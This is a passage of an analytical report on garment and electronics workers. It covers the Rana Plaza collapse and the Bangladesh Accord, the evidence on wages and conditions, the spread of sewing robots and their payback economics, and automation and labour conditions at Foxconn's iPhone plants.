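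Roksana, a survivor, told Human Rights Watch (2015) that her bosses refused to pay the day's wages or overtime to anyone who left before finishing the order. "We can't risk losing even a tiny part of it," she said of her pay. Another survivor recalled in The Independent that a production manager slapped workers who argued that the building was unsafe. Managers at Ether Tex, one of the five factories in the building, reportedly threatened to withhold a month's wages. The building fell just before nine in the morning on 24 April, killing 1,134 people and injuring about 2,500.

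The bank's staff and the garment workers faced the same cracks, but the bank sent its staff home, while garment workers would have borne the cost of staying away. A woman whose employer had not yet paid her for April could lose nearly a month's earnings. Under that threat, her work arguably became forced labour, even though she had chosen the job freely. No evidence has emerged that a buyer asked for work to continue that day. But a factory that delivered late could have to give a discount, pay for air freight or lose the next contract, and buyers set those terms.

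### How the Accord used the threat of lost orders

Many brands already inspected their suppliers before the collapse. Auditors for a European retailers' scheme had visited two of the factories in Rana Plaza, but their audits did not cover the building's structure. Audit results usually stayed private, and a brand that disliked what it found could only threaten to withdraw its own orders.

Three weeks after the collapse, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year agreement that worked as follows:

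1. Each brand signed a contract with two global union federations and several Bangladeshi unions. If it broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration.
2. Independent engineers inspected every factory that supplied a signatory, looking for structural, fire and electrical hazards.
3. The Accord published the inspection reports, along with a repair plan and deadlines for each factory.
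4. A factory that refused to make repairs received warnings, and then all the signatories had to stop buying from it.

The brands also promised to make sure factories could afford the repairs and to keep up their orders from Bangladesh for at least two years. Workers gained a complaints procedure and the right to refuse unsafe work.

The Accord got most of its force from its signatories withdrawing orders together. A factory owner with five buyers, the typical number, may accept losing one of them rather than clear a blocked fire exit. If four of the five have signed the Accord, he would lose most of his business by refusing. The agreement also kept signatories from gaining an advantage over each other by buying more cheaply from factories the others had rejected. According to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Bangladesh's garment workers and the problem of unintended consequences*, 220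 companies signed.

The unions used the arbitration clause to bring cases against two brands in 2016 and settled both, one of them for 2.3 million dollars. Several American retailers had refused to sign, partly because of this clause and partly because of the unions' role. They formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had 29 members and weaker obligations but could still withdraw orders. *Multinational enforcement of labor law* (Boudreau, 2023) reports that the Alliance suspended 179 factories in five and a half years, a large number for a group that bought from between 600 and 700 factories at a time.

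The Accord covered about 1,600 factories and two million workers. When it expired in 2018, factories had fixed roughly 85 per cent of the hazards that engineers found in the first inspections. No Bangladeshi garment factory has since had a disaster close to the scale of Rana Plaza. But in 2017 a boiler explosion killed 13 people at a factory under the Accord, which did not then inspect boilers. Together the Accord and the Alliance covered 60 to 70 per cent of the sector, leaving the government to oversee the rest. Small subcontractors were the hardest to reach.

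The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, argues that the campaign had unintended consequences, including multinationals moving out of Bangladesh. Some buyers did leave, and some factories closed. But Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020) note in *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* that Bangladesh's share of world clothing exports rose from 4.2 per cent in 2010 to 6.4 per cent in 2018, and that industry employment dipped only briefly.

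A stronger complaint is that the factories financed most of the repairs themselves, under pressure from buyers who were also pushing prices down, as Anner's survey showed. Some owners responded by raising production targets, so workers may have helped fund the safety repairs by working faster.

Bangladeshi factory owners wanted the foreign inspectors gone, and after a long court dispute the Accord handed its work in 2020 to the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, which owners, brands and unions run jointly. This worried labour groups because owners now had a say in inspecting their own factories. In 2021 brands and unions signed a new International Accord, which kept arbitration, obliged its members to support the Council's work and later expanded to Pakistan. Its current version took effect in November 2023 for three years, with automatic renewal for three more. The Alliance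 closed at the end of 2018, and 22 of its 29 members joined a successor called Nirapon.

### What the reforms did for workers

The widest evidence on pay and conditions comes from the government's Labour Force Survey. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, used six rounds of the survey from 2003 to 2016. Their triple-difference method compared garment workers with other workers, before and after the collapse, in the districts that make nearly all the exports and in the rest of the country. The export districts were Dhaka, Gazipur, Narayanganj and Chittagong, according to Nagashima (2024) in *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector?*

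In an invented example, garment pay in the export districts rises by 15 per cent and other pay there by 8, so garment workers gain 7 percentage points on their neighbours. If garment workers elsewhere gain 2 points on theirs, the estimated effect of the reforms is 5 points. The method removes the effect of anything that changed pay equally for everyone in the export districts, or for garment workers everywhere.

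Bossavie and colleagues found that hourly wages rose by about 10 per cent. Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations, enough to move an average worker to about the 79th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. The index of conditions covers matters such as sick leave, maternity leave, injuries, abuse and reported dangers, but not the risk of building collapse, which was the Accord's main concern.

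Their 2020 version reached a gloomier result from the same surveys. It compared garment workers with a weighted mix of other industries whose pay and conditions had followed similar trends before 2013. Conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations, but average wages hardly changed. Women's wages rose by about a fifth in 2013, then fell to about a fifth below their starting level by 2016, when women were also working roughly three hours more a week. There were signs that fewer women had written contracts, though contract trends in garments and the comparison industries already differed before 2013.

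The later design is probably better, because other industries in other places are a poor guide to what would have happened in Dhaka's garment factories. Heath (2024) stood by its result in the conference talk *Policy solutions to improve working conditions in export manufacturing*, presenting the reforms as having raised both wages and conditions. The improvement in conditions is well supported, since both versions find it, but the wage gain is less certain because the estimate changes so much with the comparison group.

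Neither version can separate the effects of the safety campaign from those of the 77 per cent rise in the minimum wage in December 2013. That rise affected fewer people than its size suggests, as Bossavie and colleagues estimated that under 5 per cent of garment workers had been earning less than the new minimum before the collapse.

Boudreau's study isolates one reform much more cleanly. In July 2013 Bangladesh required factories with 50 or more workers to set up safety committees with equal numbers of workers and managers. Owners saw the committees as a step towards unions, and most ignored the law. The Alliance then began enforcing it by training committee members for two days, approving a plan of work and checking on each committee for six months. Factories that did not comply could eventually be suspended.

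Because the Alliance introduced the programme in batches, Boudreau could randomly choose which factories went first. Of 84 factories, employing nearly 92,000 workers in total, 41 started immediately and 43 waited. Her team visited each factory three times over about ten months.

After about five months, compliance with the committee law was 0.20 standard deviations higher in the first group. A safety index that included a spot check of the factory floor was 0.15 standard deviations higher, roughly a move from the 50th to the 56th percentile. In the 62 factories with clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care was 15 to 16 per cent lower. Wages, employment and productivity did not change measurably. By the final visit, compliance was still higher, but the safety gain had shrunk and might have been due to chance. Well-managed factories accounted for most of the improvement, and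 badly managed ones did not improve.

These gains are small, partly because the waiting factories were also under Alliance inspection, so the experiment tests only the extra effect of a working committee. It is also too small to detect an effect on deaths. Its most useful result for the wider argument is that Boudreau found no wage cut, and Bossavie and colleagues found none in their later study. In a competitive labour market, a safer job should pay less because workers will accept a lower wage for it. But employers who had been paying workers less than they were worth could afford to improve conditions without cutting wages.

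### The machines, and the women who lost ground

Over the same period, factory owners bought machines for three main stages of production. In the cutting room, automatic spreaders lay out the cloth and computer-guided knives cut many layers at once. In sweater factories, one operator can run several computerised knitting machines, each replacing a hand-operated machine that needed its own operator. On the sewing floor, semi-automatic machines trim threads, attach buttons or set pockets, but a worker still positions the cloth. This automation is partial, and most of the sewing remains manual.

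Labour researchers in Dhaka surveyed factories and estimated that automation had cut the number of workers on an average production line by about 31 per cent. The largest fall was in cutting, which lost nearly half its workers, while sewing lost about a quarter. But a factory that needs fewer workers on each line may open more lines. The industry employed about four million people in 2013 and still employs about that many, while its annual exports have risen from about 21 billion dollars to about 39 billion. Some of that increase reflects higher prices and more expensive products, but much of it comes from each worker producing more clothing. So far, the jobs lost to machines seem to be mostly ones that growth would otherwise have created.

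Women's share of this workforce has fallen. IANS's *Women losing jobs in Bangladesh's ready-made garment industry* (2026), a news agency's summary of reporting by Dhaka's Daily Star, cites figures from the exporters' association that put women at about 80 per cent of garment workers between 1980 and 1994, 70 per cent by 2005 and about 53 per cent in 2021 and 2023.

Automation cannot explain the whole fall in women's share of the workforce, because 10 of the 27 percentage points had been lost by 2005, before most of the new machines arrived. Part of the early decline came from the growth of sweater factories, which employed many men. The number of women still rose, from an estimated 1.4 million of about two million workers in 2005 to 2.1 million of about four million in 2023.

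Cutting and hand knitting were mostly men's jobs, so the machines that saved the most labour there should, on their own, have raised women's share of the workforce. But on the sewing floor, the helpers who snipped threads and passed pieces along were largely women. The owners' choice of workers for the new jobs seems to have mattered most. IANS reports that nearly a third of women had not finished primary school, compared with 18 per cent of men, and that men could operate a wider range of machines. Factories rarely trained women to close the gap. An expensive machine has to run day and night to pay for itself, and owners avoid putting women on night shifts, citing their safety. Women held fewer than 15 per cent of supervisors' posts, and many owners believed that men worked faster.

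Some women left for reasons unrelated to machines. Older women with children returned to their villages as life near the factories became harder, and IANS cites verbal abuse by supervisors as a major reason women leave the industry years before men.

If factories hire fewer women, later generations of girls may also be less likely to go to school. In earlier work, Heath and Mushfiq Mobarak found that an eight-year-old girl was 13 percentage points more likely to be in school once women in her village had begun garment work.

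### Layoffs and unrest in 2026

At least 20,000 workers across Bangladesh, most of them in garments, lost their jobs in the first half of 2026, according to Singsit's *Data shows 20,000 Bangladesh RMG workers laid off in first half 2026* (2026). That is about half a per cent of the garment workforce, though news reports probably miss many small dismissals. IANS's *Automation, AI to likely disrupt 40 pc of Bangladesh's jobs* (2026), which appeared the same week, does not show that machines caused these layoffs, because the 40 per cent is a forecast of how many workers could face disruption.

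Most of the reported causes of the 2026 layoffs are factors other than automation. *Harte Zeiten für die Frauen an den Nähmaschinen* (Biswas, 2026) cites falling demand, rising costs and stronger competition from India and Vietnam. IANS adds political uncertainty and trouble with bank loans, which closed some factories, and reports that some employers used the crisis as an excuse to dismiss women. A closure lays off a factory's entire workforce, while automation usually removes only part of it. Automation probably explains only a small share of the layoffs, but it may make them last longer, because if orders recover and go to better-equipped factories, those factories will need fewer workers to fill them.

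People who kept their jobs mostly worked in safer buildings than in 2013, but there is little sign that their hours improved. Workers in Anner's study averaged more than 63 hours a week three years after the collapse, and a 2022 report cited by IANS described 12-hour days. The minimum wage rose from 5,300 taka a month in December 2013 to 12,500 ten years later. But with official inflation of roughly 5 to 10 per cent a year, prices in 2026 were about 2.4 times their 2013 level, so by late 2026 the 12,500 taka bought about what 5,300 had bought in 2013.

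In early November 2026, workers demanded 30,000 taka a month, about 240 dollars. They blocked roads and vandalised factories, police fired tear gas, and 679 factories stopped production, according to The Straits Times' *Bangladesh garment factories shut again as wage protests turn violent* (2026). Babul Akhter, a union leader on the government's new wage board, said owners who could not pay properly should negotiate better prices with buyers. The owners cited higher costs and weak demand. Protests continued in mid-November, when The Hitavada's *Fresh labour unrest shuts garment factories in Desh* (2026) reported that 13 more factories had shut indefinitely.

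The wage board approved 17,000 taka, a 36 per cent rise. On the same rough inflation figures, that buys about a third more than the 2013 minimum did. Most factories had reopened by 30 November. By then, retailers including Zara, H&M and Marks & Spencer had moved about $254 million of orders out of Bangladesh, mostly to India, according to The Straits Times' *Bangladesh garment workers return to factories as protests ease* (2026).

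That is less than 1 per cent of a year's garment exports, but all three companies had signed the Accord in 2013. The Accord made a factory's orders depend on its safety, but there is no equivalent for wages. No contract stopped these buyers from leaving when workers asked for higher pay. Shilpi Khatun, a garment worker, told Reuters that she could manage on the new wage if the government controlled rents and food prices. She feared that buyers would keep moving their orders, and that she would lose first her overtime and then her job.

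## Robots that sew

Bangladeshi factory owners have automated much of their cutting and knitting, but people still do most of the sewing, as they do in almost every clothing factory in the world. *AI and Thermoplastics Helps Robots Sew*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, calls clothing the last trillion-dollar industry whose workers make most of the product by hand. Engineers have tried for decades to automate sewing, and since 2016 several companies have announced that they had succeeded.

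### Why cloth is hard to handle

Industrial sewing machines already stitch faster and more evenly than anyone could by hand. The worker handles the cloth, taking one piece off a pile, smoothing it, matching its edge to another piece and guiding both through the machine. Robots do similar work on car doors because metal keeps its shape, so a program can calculate the position of every point from one corner. A shirt panel may stretch, fold or slide, so a program can calculate little about the rest of it from one corner.

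Even picking up a single piece of cloth is hard for a robot. Cut panels lie in stacks and cling together, so a gripper may lift two or none. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), Lou Lingtong, a manager at the Chinese robot maker Aitu, compares the task to picking up tofu, since a tight grip deforms the cloth and a loose one drops it. The right grip also depends on the material, because silk slides and denim is thick and stiff.

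Joining two pieces is harder because they move while the machine sews them. A toothed bar under the needle pulls the lower layer forward, while a metal foot presses on the upper layer and holds it back slightly. If the upper layer lags by 1 per cent on a 60-centimetre side seam, the two ends finish 6 millimetres apart. A sewing worker feels the layers shifting and corrects them with her fingers. When she sets a sleeve, she also has to join two curved edges of different lengths without puckering the fabric.

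Errors add up across a garment. A T-shirt takes 10 to 20 sewing steps and a man's dress shirt up to 80, according to Robohub. If a robot succeeded at each step 97 per cent of the time, only about one dress shirt in eleven would get through all 80 steps without an error. In 2018 the chief executive of Crystal Group, one of the world's largest clothing manufacturers, said that robots could not match people on cost or quality.

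### Stiff cloth, fast cameras and glue

Jonathan Zornow, an American inventor, changed the cloth instead of the robot. His company, Sewbo, soaks fabric in a plastic that dissolves in water. The fabric becomes as stiff as cardboard, so an ordinary industrial robot can pick it up, bend it into a sleeve and hold it against another piece while a normal machine sews the seam. Hot water then washes the plastic out. In 2016 Sewbo used this method to make a T-shirt, which Zornow called the first garment sewn by a robot.

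Sewbo has since worked with Siemens, Levi Strauss and others on a project with $547,000 in US federal funding and $637,000 from the participants. The team moved on to harder operations, including hems, pockets and curved seams. One partner, the uniform maker Bluewater Defense, doubts that stiffened cloth will be the breakthrough. Its chief executive told ASME that robots assisting skilled operators were more likely to work. Zornow said in 2018 that full automation would take "a very long time, if ever".

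SoftWear Automation, a spin-out from Georgia Tech, kept the cloth soft. Its machines photograph the fabric a thousand times a second, follow individual threads and use small motors to correct the cloth's position as it goes under the needle. The work grew out of a law requiring the US armed forces to buy American-made uniforms, when few Americans still knew how to sew. The Pentagon's research agency paid for the first prototype.

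In 2017 the Chinese manufacturer Tianyuan Garments, which made more than 20 million T-shirts a year for Adidas, agreed to put SoftWear's machines on 21 production lines in Arkansas. Its chairman said each shirt would cost 33 cents and "even the cheapest labor market can't compete with us". The 33 cents can only have covered the sewing, because the fabric alone costs more. SoftWear also said its machines would be on track to make 30 million pieces a year by the end of 2017. If all of those came from the Arkansas lines, each line would have to finish a shirt every 22 seconds all year, without stopping for breakdowns or changes of style.

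Robohub could not establish in January 2018 whether SoftWear had met the target. Cheap labour has certainly remained competitive, as Bangladesh's growing exports show.

CreateMe, based near San Francisco, joins fabric with adhesive instead of stitching it. Its founder, Campbell Myers, told Robotics & Automation News that sewing suits human hands because someone has to keep realigning the cloth while it moves. CreateMe's robots hold the panels still, lay a line of adhesive as little as a millimetre wide and press the pieces together. This keeps the two layers from creeping apart, although the robot still has to place each panel accurately. The company is also developing an adhesive that releases when heated, so that recyclers can separate the panels.

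CreateMe's technology was first used in women's lingerie. In February, Inside Denim's *Partnership to advance automation in apparel making* (2026) reported that the New York shirt brand UNTUCKit would sell about 50,000 of CreateMe's glued T-shirts a year from the autumn, made in the United States from American cotton. At its promised speed, one of the Arkansas lines would have made that many in 13 days. Borneman (2026) reported in the trade magazine Textile World that by September CreateMe was hiring senior managers to speed up its commercial launch.

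### Adidas's Speedfactories

Adidas made the best-known attempt to bring automated production back to rich countries. It made running shoes, which are easier to automate than shirts because machines can knit most of the upper in one piece and mould the sole. The German plastics firm Oechsler ran Adidas's two Speedfactories, one in Ansbach, in southern Germany, and the other near Atlanta. Computerised knitting machines, robots and 3D printers did much of the work, and each plant was meant to employ about 160 people. Adidas wanted to get new designs into nearby shops within days or weeks, instead of the months that shoes from Asia took.

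Adidas's two Speedfactories were each meant to make about 500,000 pairs of shoes a year, together about a quarter of 1 per cent of the roughly 400 million pairs the company was selling. In November 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both by April 2020 and install the technology at two of its suppliers, in China and Vietnam. It said this would make better use of capacity and allow more freedom in design, since the Speedfactories could make only a narrow range of shoes.

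The machines therefore moved towards cheap labour. More than 90 per cent of Adidas's products already came from Asia, along with most of the materials, moulds and people who knew how to solve production problems. An automated plant in Germany saved on wages and shipping but had none of this nearby. Reshoring, or moving production back to the country where the goods are sold, may need a network of suppliers to move with the factory. CreateMe's T-shirt avoids some of this difficulty because it has few parts and uses American cotton.

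### Aitu's humanoid sewing robots

The most advanced project in 2026 is run by Aitu in China. Aitu belongs to Jack Technology, which makes about one in three of the world's industrial sewing machines, according to DoNews' *杰克科技被机构盯上，背后藏着什么新故事？*. On 28 October Aitu launched a robot called Aini at 308,000 yuan, or about 45,000 dollars. It has a humanlike upper body with two arms, but rolls on wheels and has grippers instead of hands. Aitu had bought a pair of robotic hands to play rock-paper-scissors with visitors at a trade fair, and they broke within a day.

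Aini is about the size and shape of a person, so it can use sewing tables, chairs and doorways built for people and move to another workstation when the factory changes styles. It picks up a cut piece, lays it flat, lines it up and passes it to an automatic machine that stitches it. Aitu trained the robot's control model on about 100,000 hours of sewing data, much of it from working production lines.

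Its speed has risen quickly. Lou said that a 2025 demonstration model worked at 18 or 19 per cent of a person's pace and that the 2026 version could reach 35 or even 40 per cent (王 and 陆, 2026, *机器人会“踩”缝纫机了 一台顶两三个人*). By November it worked at 40 to 96 per cent of a person's pace across five shirt operations, including collars, cuffs and buttonholes, according to *被“00后”抛弃的流水线，正在押注机器人* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Jack's chairman, Ruan Jixiang, expects the robots to match human speed on some common production lines in the first half of 2027.

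Aitu reports that the robot separates single pieces of cloth correctly 97 per cent of the time and that more than 98 per cent of the resulting sewing passes inspection, but these figures cover only one product in one fabric. On the five shirt operations Aitu tested at the manufacturer Chenfeng, the overall success rate was 90 to 96 per cent. At 95 per cent, one piece in 20 goes wrong. If each piece took 40 seconds, somebody would have to step in every 13 minutes, or about every two minutes on a line with seven robots. The robot still cannot handle mesh fabrics, folded hems or three-dimensional seams, and a technician has to set it up for each task.

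Sunrise Group, a large Chinese manufacturer, has put seven of the robots on a shirt line together with automatic cutting and delivery. Aitu says the line used to need 40 workers and now needs 12, and makes 1,000 plain shirts in a 20-hour day. Some of that reduction comes from the cutting and delivery equipment, which also replaced people. If the 12 workers are a single shift, two shifts would need 24 people and the line would save 16 jobs instead of 28.

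*时装厂来了机器人裁缝* (叶, 2026) gives an independent account of the robots at work. Its reporter visited the Chinese fashion company Peacebird in Ningbo on 18 November, when the company had eight of the robots and was testing them on cuffs, collars and button plackets. The reporter watched one set a cuff piece down slightly out of place, nudge it to the left and turn to fetch the next. Red dots on the cloth helped it find the right position. It worked at 50 to 70 per cent of a person's speed, partly because it waited for the machine to finish each piece before picking up another.

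Peacebird classes these operations as simple. They make up more than 70 per cent of the steps in its garments, so a robot that could do only these would still affect most sewing jobs. About 10 per cent of the steps, such as fitting zips, are in the hardest class. Aitu's chief executive, Zhang Hanwen, expects machines to handle the great majority of production steps within about ten years.

### Does the robot replace two or three people?

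Aitu says that each robot replaces two or three workers and pays for itself in 18 to 24 months. The number of workers replaced depends on the robot's speed and its hours:

workers replaced = speed compared with a person × hours the robot runs ÷ hours in a worker's shift

At 40 per cent of human speed, the figure Lou gave in August, a robot running 20 hours a day does 8 hours of human work, or one normal shift. Replacing two workers at that speed would take 40 hours of running time a day, and replacing three would take 60. At the 50 to 70 per cent seen at Peacebird, a robot replaces 1.25 to 1.75 workers, or fewer if they work long days, as garment workers often do.

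The payback period depends on the number of workers replaced. Chinese migrant workers in manufacturing earned an average of 5,126 yuan (about 745 dollars) a month in 2025. Employers also pay for insurance, recruitment and training, which the table includes at an assumed 30 per cent of wages. The calculation leaves out repairs, electricity and installation, so the true payback period would be longer.

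For Bangladesh the table uses the new minimum wage of 17,000 taka, about 136 dollars, with the same 30 per cent added.

| Robot's speed | Workers replaced in a 20-hour day | Payback in China | Payback in Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.0 | 46 months | 21 years |
| 60% | 1.5 | 31 months | 14 years |
| 80% | 2.0 | 23 months | 10.5 years |
| 100% | 2.5 | 18 months | 8.5 years |

Aitu's estimate of 18 to 24 months therefore fits a robot working at 80 to 100 per cent of human speed, which the current one reaches only on its best operations. Xinhua reported in July that the 18-month estimate applied "at the current level of efficiency", but at the speeds Lou gave a month later, the period would be nearly four years. The estimate may become accurate soon, since the robot's speed roughly doubled between 2025 and the summer of 2026 and has risen again since. It also assumes a full order book.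 A small factory with irregular orders, or with styles that change every few days, would leave the robot idle much of the time.

### The price at which it would pay in Bangladesh

In Bangladesh the robot would not be worth buying at today's price. At 60 per cent of human speed it would save a factory about 3,200 dollars a year, or 7 per cent of its price. Bangladeshi banks have charged well over 10 per cent on business loans in recent years, so if an owner borrowed the full price, the savings would not cover the interest. If upkeep came to a tenth of the purchase price a year, it would also cost more than the robot saved.

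Many workers earn more than the minimum wage. With overtime, the women in Anner's survey took home nearly 50% more than the legal minimum. At the same ratio, workers today would earn about 200 dollars, which would shorten the payback periods in the last column by about a third. Even a robot as fast as a person would then take nearly six years to pay for itself.

Aitu promises that the robot will pay back its price within two years in China. For it to do so in Bangladesh, the price would have to fall to about 6,400 dollars, a seventh of the current one, if the robot works at 60 per cent of human speed and workers earn the minimum wage. At full human speed and a wage of 200 dollars, the price would have to fall to about 15,600 dollars, roughly a third of the current one.

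Robots that cannot sew already cost less than that. The Shenzhen company EngineAI said in August that a humanoid able to do practical work now cost under 100,000 yuan (about 14,500 dollars), down from more than a million three years earlier, according to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026). Unitree, another Chinese maker, cut the starting price of its R1 model to 29,900 yuan, according to eHangzhou's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). These machines cannot handle cloth, and Lou argues that Aitu's advantage lies in its data from real production lines, since other firms could build the same hardware or better. But if the price of sewing robots fell at the rate EngineAI describes, it would reach the Bangladeshi break-even range in about 1.5 to 2.5 years. This extrapolates from one company's claim, though it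 does suggest that low wages may protect these jobs for years but probably not for decades.

Sewing robots in China could affect Bangladeshi workers before any are installed in Dhaka. With its cost spread over five years, today's robot comes to about 500 dollars a month for each worker it replaces if it sews at 60 per cent of a person's speed, and about 300 if it sews as fast as a person. A Chinese worker costs her employer around 970 dollars a month on the assumptions above, and a Bangladeshi worker between 180 and 260. So a Chinese factory with robots as fast as people would pay only a little more for simple sewing than a factory in Dhaka. It could also deliver sooner, because it would be close to the mills that supply much of Bangladesh's woven cloth.

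Buyers could then ask Bangladeshi suppliers to match the price or deadline of an automated line in China. That can lower the price buyers will pay for a Bangladeshi worker's shirts, so a machine in another country can lower her wage much as one in her own factory does in the bargaining model.

### Who buys the machines, and why

Manufacturers and investors in China and the United States own nearly all of this technology. Jack controls Aitu. SoftWear raised 7.5 million dollars in a round led by a venture firm that its chief executive helped to manage. At Aitu's launch, 11 companies signed agreements for individual robots and six for complete lines, according to 中金在线's *杰克科技全球首发“艾妮”缝制机器人，十余家头部客户现场签约* (2026). The signatories included Peacebird, the Chinese coat maker Bosideng and Luen Thai, a Hong Kong supplier with factories in several poorer Asian countries. The Chinese government is encouraging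 factories to use humanoid robots, and wants enough capacity to deploy them by the ten thousand by the end of 2026.

Few of the robots are at work yet. In late October Jack warned its shareholders that the robots brought in very little revenue or profit and that large-scale use was uncertain. It earns most of its money from machines that people operate, some of which now use AI. According to 第一财经's *杰克科技：首款AI缝纫机目前月产能达2000台* (2026), Jack can make 2,000 units a month of a new sewing machine that adjusts its own settings, which shortens training and speeds up the operator. For the next few years, this sort of partial automation will probably reach far more sewing workers than the humanoids will.

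Chinese owners most often say they are turning to robots because they cannot find workers. The national textile association reports that clothing firms are short of 20 to 30 per cent of the people they need. The average migrant worker is now 43, and the share aged 21 to 30 fell from 21.1 per cent in 2020 to 15.8 per cent in 2025. Ruan adds that labour costs are rising while order prices fall, and that buyers want small batches quickly. Clothing companies' profits fell by 27 per cent in 2025, leaving an average margin of about 4 per cent. Chinese suppliers thus face the same pressure on prices and deadlines as those in Anner's survey, and robots are one way to respond.

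Zhang also wants to keep clothing production from moving to Southeast Asia. CreateMe's Myers argues that long lead times make brands order too much of the wrong thing, and that automated plants near the shops would cut both waste and the need for scarce sewing skills. Both companies would keep work in China or the United States that might otherwise go to poorer countries.

Discussions of sewing robots seldom consider workers' welfare, although it was the main concern of the Vice essay. Lou mentions shifts that run from eight in the morning to ten at night, but only to explain why young people refuse the jobs. He lists several advantages of the robot, including that it does not tire, has no mood swings, and needs no social insurance or sick leave. Owners who reason this way will buy robots where social insurance and sick leave cost the most. The first sewing workers replaced by robots will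 therefore tend to be relatively well paid, in countries where many are already leaving the work.

Lou says that far more Chinese garment workers retire or quit each year than robots replace, so for now the machines there mostly fill vacancies. Ruan claims that young workers are also leaving the industry in South Asia and Africa, but this is hard to reconcile with the layoffs in Bangladesh in 2026.

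## Robots and assembly workers in China's electronics factories

China's electronics factories began using robots in large numbers well before its clothing factories did, so they show more clearly what automation does to the workers who stay. Labour investigators have watched Foxconn more closely than any other company there. Foxconn is a Taiwanese supplier with most of its plants in mainland China, and it assembles most iPhones for Apple.

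### The promise of a million robots

In 2010 a series of young workers, 14 by the usual count, killed themselves at Foxconn's plants in Shenzhen, in southern China. The suicide rate in the company's workforce of nearly a million was below the national rate, which some commentators cited in its defence. This defence is weak, because people in work normally have a lower risk than a whole population that includes the old and the sick. Foxconn's founder, Terry Gou, gave a more informative figure in May 2010, when he said that nine of the first 11 workers who had killed themselves or tried to had been at the company for less than a year. Fortune (2016) repeated the figure in a photo caption.

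In July 2011 Gou announced that Foxconn would install a million robots within three years. Fortune (2011) reported the plan alongside the suicides, described it as a way for the company to solve its labour problems, and said the robots would replace 500,000 workers. Gou himself cited efficiency and rising wages.

Ilian Bonev, a robotics professor in Montreal, compared Foxconn's promise with world robot production in CoRo Blog's *The truth about Foxconn’s Foxbot industrial robots*. Manufacturers worldwide had built about two million industrial robots in half a century, and about half were still running. To keep its promise, Foxconn would have had to double the number in use by itself, but by late 2012 it had built about 30,000.

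In 2016 Foxconn had about 40,000 robots, hundreds of thousands of other automated machines and still a million employees, according to South China Morning Post's *Foxconn hits bumps in road to full automation*. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024) mention in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* that Foxconn replaced more than 400,000 jobs with robots between 2012 and 2016. That would be ten jobs for each robot, so simpler machines must have replaced most of those jobs. Foxconn's workforce fell by only about 200,000 over roughly the same years, so the 400,000 may include people who moved to other work in the company or whom it would otherwise have hired.

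Foxconn's head of automation, Dai Jia-peng, told the South China Morning Post that the company had automated up to 70 per cent of its mechanical processes, but that machines could do only about 5 per cent of assembly-line tasks. The robots pressed, printed, polished and tested parts, jobs in which a rigid part sits in a known position and the robot repeats one movement. Dai said machines could not yet match people's hand-eye coordination. An assembly worker may have to bend a ribbon cable into a socket a few millimetres wide, feel it click and peel off a film without scratching the glass.

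His other reason was financial. A phone model sells for about a year before a new design replaces it, so a factory has to recover the cost of an automated line built around one design in that time, while a worker can learn the new model in days.

Some of the automation clearly made work safer, because each polishing job a robot takes over keeps a worker away from metal dust. In May 2011, aluminium dust exploded in a Foxconn workshop in Chengdu, in western China, killing four of the workers who were polishing iPad cases there.

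### Apple's plan to halve the assembly line

Apple began to push harder for automation after the autumn of 2022. That October, Foxconn's plant in Zhengzhou, in central China, the largest iPhone factory in the world, kept its workers on site under Covid rules. Thousands left, many of them on foot. Foxconn offered bonuses to attract replacements, who protested in November that the company had changed the terms after they arrived. They clashed with police, and iPhone production suffered. Foxconn apologised for what it called a technical error and offered 10,000 yuan, about 1,400 dollars, to new recruits who agreed to leave.

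For a few weeks before Christmas these workers had leverage, because Apple could not quickly get its phones made elsewhere. Soon afterwards Sabih Khan, then Apple's head of operations, told managers to cut the number of workers on final assembly lines by up to half, according to Asia Business Daily's *Apple Angry Over Strike... "iPhone Assembly Automation, 50% Workforce Reduction*, which summarises reporting by The Information. Apple also revived automation projects it had shelved because of their cost.

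By 2023 machines were fitting metal brackets and flexible circuit boards to the iPhone 15 without human help, 9to5Mac (2024) reported. Some processes needed up to 30 per cent fewer workers, according to heise online's *Apple wants to automate iPhone production*. But the machinery could cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Cult of Mac reported that the assemblers resisted the change. Apple dropped a plan to have machines install the buttons on the iPhone 16 because too many came out defective, according to AppleMagazine.

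Between 2022 and 2023, the number of workers whose hours Apple monitors at its suppliers fell from 1.6 million to 1.4 million. Automation may explain part of the drop, but so may a fall in orders.

Foxconn's profit margin of around 3 per cent, lower than that of the Bangladeshi garment factories in Anner's survey, helps explain its reluctance to pay. But Foxconn has come to depend less on Apple, whose share of its revenue fell from more than half to less than 29 per cent by mid-2026, as Lovejoy (2026) reported in *Foxconn used to make half its revenue from Apple*. Servers for AI and other network equipment now bring in more than half of revenue, according to DoNews. Foxconn would therefore lose less than before if Apple moved orders elsewhere. In Bangladesh, suppliers that got better prices from buyers did not pass them on to workers, and there is no evidence yet that Foxconn has shared its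 gains with workers.

### What investigators found in Zhengzhou

Between February and September 2025, investigators from China Labor Watch, a New York campaign group, took jobs on the production lines in Zhengzhou and talked to 102 workers. *Apple's Dependence on China in Its Supply Chain* (2025) presents their findings alongside those of the group's last investigation there, in 2019. The plant was making the iPhone 17 and employed between 150,000 and 200,000 people. Over half were dispatch workers, whom labour agencies hire and send to the factory.

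| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dispatch workers (legal limit 10 per cent) | 50–55 per cent | Over 50 per cent |
| Monthly overtime in peak season (legal limit 36 hours) | 100–130 hours | 76–84 hours, with some workers over 130 |
| Basic monthly pay | About 2,100 yuan | 2,100–2,400 yuan |
| Monthly pay with overtime | About 3,000 yuan | About 3,000 yuan |
| Underage workers | Some | None found |
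| Verbal abuse and harassment | Frequent | Widespread |

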